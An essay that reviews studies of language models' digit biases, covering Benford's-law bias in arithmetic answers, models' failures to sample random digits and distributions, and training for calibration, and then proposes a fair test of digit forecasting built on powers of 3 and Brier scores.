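In text, many more numbers begin with 1 than with 9, so a language model might write too many small digits even where all digits are equally likely. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) tested this in *Benford's Curse*. They counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, and found that the frequencies closely follow Benford's law. They then wrote seven sets of more than 1,000 arithmetic problems each, designed so that the digits 0 to 9 were equally common in the correct answers.

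Shao and colleagues tested six open models, and all six wrote too many small digits. In answers from Mistral-7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. The bias was stronger in wrong answers. In each wrong answer, they recorded the first digit that differed from the correct answer, and for Mistral-7B these digits closely followed Benford's law.

Part of that match may arise because some answers are wrong from their first digit onwards. The leading digits of miscalculated numbers of many sizes would roughly follow Benford's law even if the model had no bias. The benchmark balances digits over all places of the answers, so it doesn't test leading digits separately.

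To find the source of the bias, Shao and colleagues examined the models' neurons, the units that make up each layer. The preference for small digits appeared mainly in the last layers. The researchers scored how strongly each neuron favoured each digit, and the totals had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits.

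Turning the neurons off lowered the share of 1s in all 16 reported combinations of model and task, but it barely changed the accuracy, which rose by at most 1.34 percentage points and fell by at most 1.42. When Mistral-7B had to find roots to the nearest whole number, the share of 1s fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but still fewer than 1% of its answers were right. The bias does cause some errors. One model solved 366k + 9029 = 14885 as k = 161, and gave the correct answer of 16 with the neurons off. But most errors must have other causes. Shao and colleagues don't claim that the training text produces the bias, since showing that would require training models on altered text. The models they tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

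A bias towards the digit 1 would help a model on the Benford sentences but hurt it on the digits of pi, so a good answer to the Benford question alone is weak evidence that the model has worked out the right frequency.

### Asking for a random digit

Models do not favor small digits when asked for a random one. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probabilities and recorded the next-token probabilities. The table gives the results for OLMo3-7B before and after it was trained as a reasoning model. Both versions had to answer without reasoning.

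| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (%) | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| After (%) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If we used these percentages as forecasts for equally frequent digits, the average log loss would be 3.38 bits before the extra training and 6.47 bits after it. The lowest possible average is 3.32 bits, the entropy of the digits. The model was nearly calibrated before the extra training and poorly calibrated after it. Gu and colleagues saw the same change in Qwen3-8B.

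Larger models also fail at this task. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, with equal probabilities, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. An attacker who chose the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time if the model chose evenly, but 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities, didn't fix this. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to answer 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise. It answered 1 in two of 100 trials, much as if it were predicting the more likely outcome each time.

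The broadest test, in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026), covered 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 15 distributions. Each model had to produce 1,000 numbers from each distribution, once in a single reply and once through 1,000 separate requests. A statistical test checked whether the numbers fitted the distribution. With a single reply, the best model passed for 40% of the distributions and the median model for 7%. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models passed for none.

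One of the distributions was a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.7, which is almost exactly the chance that a power of 3 does not begin with a 1. When the samples were requested separately, the share of 1s differed from 0.7 by at least 0.27 for eight of the 11 models. Always answering 1 would give an error of 0.30.

Models do better within a single reply because they can correct an imbalance in what they have already written. The numbers are still not independent. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier digits, the overall frequencies were nearly even, but the model tended to avoid digits it had just used. A forecaster who knew this could predict the next digit better than chance.

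Capable models can turn a random seed they are given into a draw from a specified distribution, as Gu and colleagues also found. They do less well when asked to invent the seed themselves. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its supposedly random strings with the same characters, "K7mP9xQ2".

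This means we can't estimate a model's probability for a digit by counting how often it writes that digit. Language models could still forecast digits well, since a forecaster only has to state a probability.

### Training models to match a distribution

Further training can correct much of this failure. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to draw numbers from distributions named in the prompt. They used 24 families of distributions for training and 12 others for testing, including biased coins and mixtures with several peaks.

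They compared two training methods. The first trains the model on the exact probability of every possible next token, which for a digit with Benford's frequencies would be 30.1% for "1", 17.6% for "2" and so on. The second trains the model to predict many random draws from the distribution as ordinary text. The first method needed 189 training steps and the second needed 1,988, because exact probabilities carry more information per example.

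The next table shows the median error over the 12 families that the models had not seen in training. The error is the average distance a model's numbers would have to move to match the distribution, divided by the width of the range that contains the middle 90% of the distribution.

| Model | Before training | Trained on exact probabilities | Trained on random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.237 | 0.209 |
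| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

A few extremely large numbers account for part of GPT-OSS-20B's high initial error. Across all 12 models, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four.

Some of the improvement carried over to requests in ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues made 102 requests such as "Name a random city", 100 times each. After training on exact probabilities, Qwen3-14B's share of distinct answers rose from 10.9% to 49.1%, but Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 36.4% to 18.8%. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. After training, its most common answer came up about 40% of the time, still far above one in seven.

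The training also substantially lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A combined score on five general tests fell from 0.463 to 0.332 for GPT-OSS-20B but rose from 0.682 to 0.719 for Qwen3-14B. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning makes models reason less on problems that need it.

Benford's law was not among the 36 families. More importantly, every prompt named the distribution, whereas a forecaster in the Benford test has to find the right frequency itself. A model trained this way could probably produce leading 1s at a rate of 30.1% if told to, even if it couldn't work out that this is the right rate for powers of 3.

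### What a fair digit test needs

No published study appears to have asked language models for the probabilities of digits they could not compute. The numbers 3↑^n 3 would be a poor choice for such a study. The reference probability that their first digit is 1 is 0.301, but only the first two numbers have known first digits, 2 and 7, so a model that always gave a probability of 0 would get a perfect score. We could compare the model's answers with 0.301 instead, but that figure is published, and a model that remembered it from the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues would be like the program that simply prints log10(2).

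A fair test needs questions whose answers the examiner knows and the model can't look up. Well-known positions in pi are unsuitable. People have used the trillionth decimal digit, a 2, as an example often enough to remember it, and the 87,653rd digit, which Garrabrant and colleagues used, is in any published list of the first 100,000. Random positions among the 314 trillion known digits are safe, because the full list, at one byte per digit, would take up 14 times as much space as the Olmo-Mix-1124 collection.

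The model also must not be able to calculate the answer, so it can't have a tool that runs code. The examiner also has to limit how much it writes before answering, because Gu and colleagues found that strong models can run simple pseudorandom generators step by step in their written reasoning. Small numbers are too easy even without written reasoning. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), Llama 2 and Mistral confidently gave the correct first digit of products of multi-digit numbers.

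### A test with known answers

We can still ask about powers of 3 if we choose exponents that are too long for the model but not for a computer. Suppose n is a random 1,000-digit number. A laptop can find the first digit of 3^n almost instantly, but someone working by hand would have to know log10(3) to more than 1,000 decimal places and do several thousand single-digit multiplications. A model limited to 500 tokens can't write out that much work. And since n runs through ordinary whole numbers, Weyl's theorem gives the share of leading 1s, so we don't have to assume it, as we do in the Benford test.

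The test could consist of 3,000 questions of each of three kinds, in random order:

| Claim | Share that are true | Best Brier score without long calculations | Score for always answering 0.301 | Score for always answering 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3^n begins with a 1, for a random 1,000-digit n | 30.1% | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.251 |
| The digit of pi at a random known position beyond the first trillion is a 1 | 10% | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.090 |
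| 3^n ends in a 1, for a random 1,000-digit n | 25% | 0 | 0.190 | 0.210 |

The questions about pi would show whether a model favours the digit 1 in general. The questions about last digits would show whether it gives a base rate even for claims it has time to settle. These questions are easy because 3^n ends in a 1 exactly when n is divisible by 4, which can be checked from the last two digits of n.

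With 3,000 questions of each kind, we could detect fairly small errors. If a model always gave a probability of 0.25 that 3^n begins with a 1, we could compare its score with that of a constant answer of 0.301 on each question, which removes most of the chance variation. The expected difference would then be about three standard errors. Detecting a constant answer of 1/9 equally clearly would take only about 210 questions. A score below about 0.200 would be more than three standard errors better than the best constant answer, which would suggest that the model had calculated some of the digits or had access to the answers.

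To check that a model can use Benford's law and hasn't just memorised 30.1%, we could ask it whether the first two digits of 3^n are between 37 and 52. This is true for log10(53/37), or 15.6%, of exponents, a figure the model is unlikely to have read.

The examiner should ask each first-digit question in two separate conversations, once for a probability and once for the digit, and also record the next-token probabilities. A model might always give a probability of 0.3 that the first digit is 1, and also always guess 1. Both responses would be right under Benford's law, but treating each guess as a probability of 100% would wrongly give the model a Brier score of 0.699.

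Repeating the test with higher limits on reasoning would show whether the model's probabilities depend on what it has time to compute. They should stay near 0.301 while the multiplication is out of reach, then move to 0 or 1 once the model can finish it. If the model can finish it under every practical limit, the examiner could switch to bits from a long chain of SHA-256 steps.
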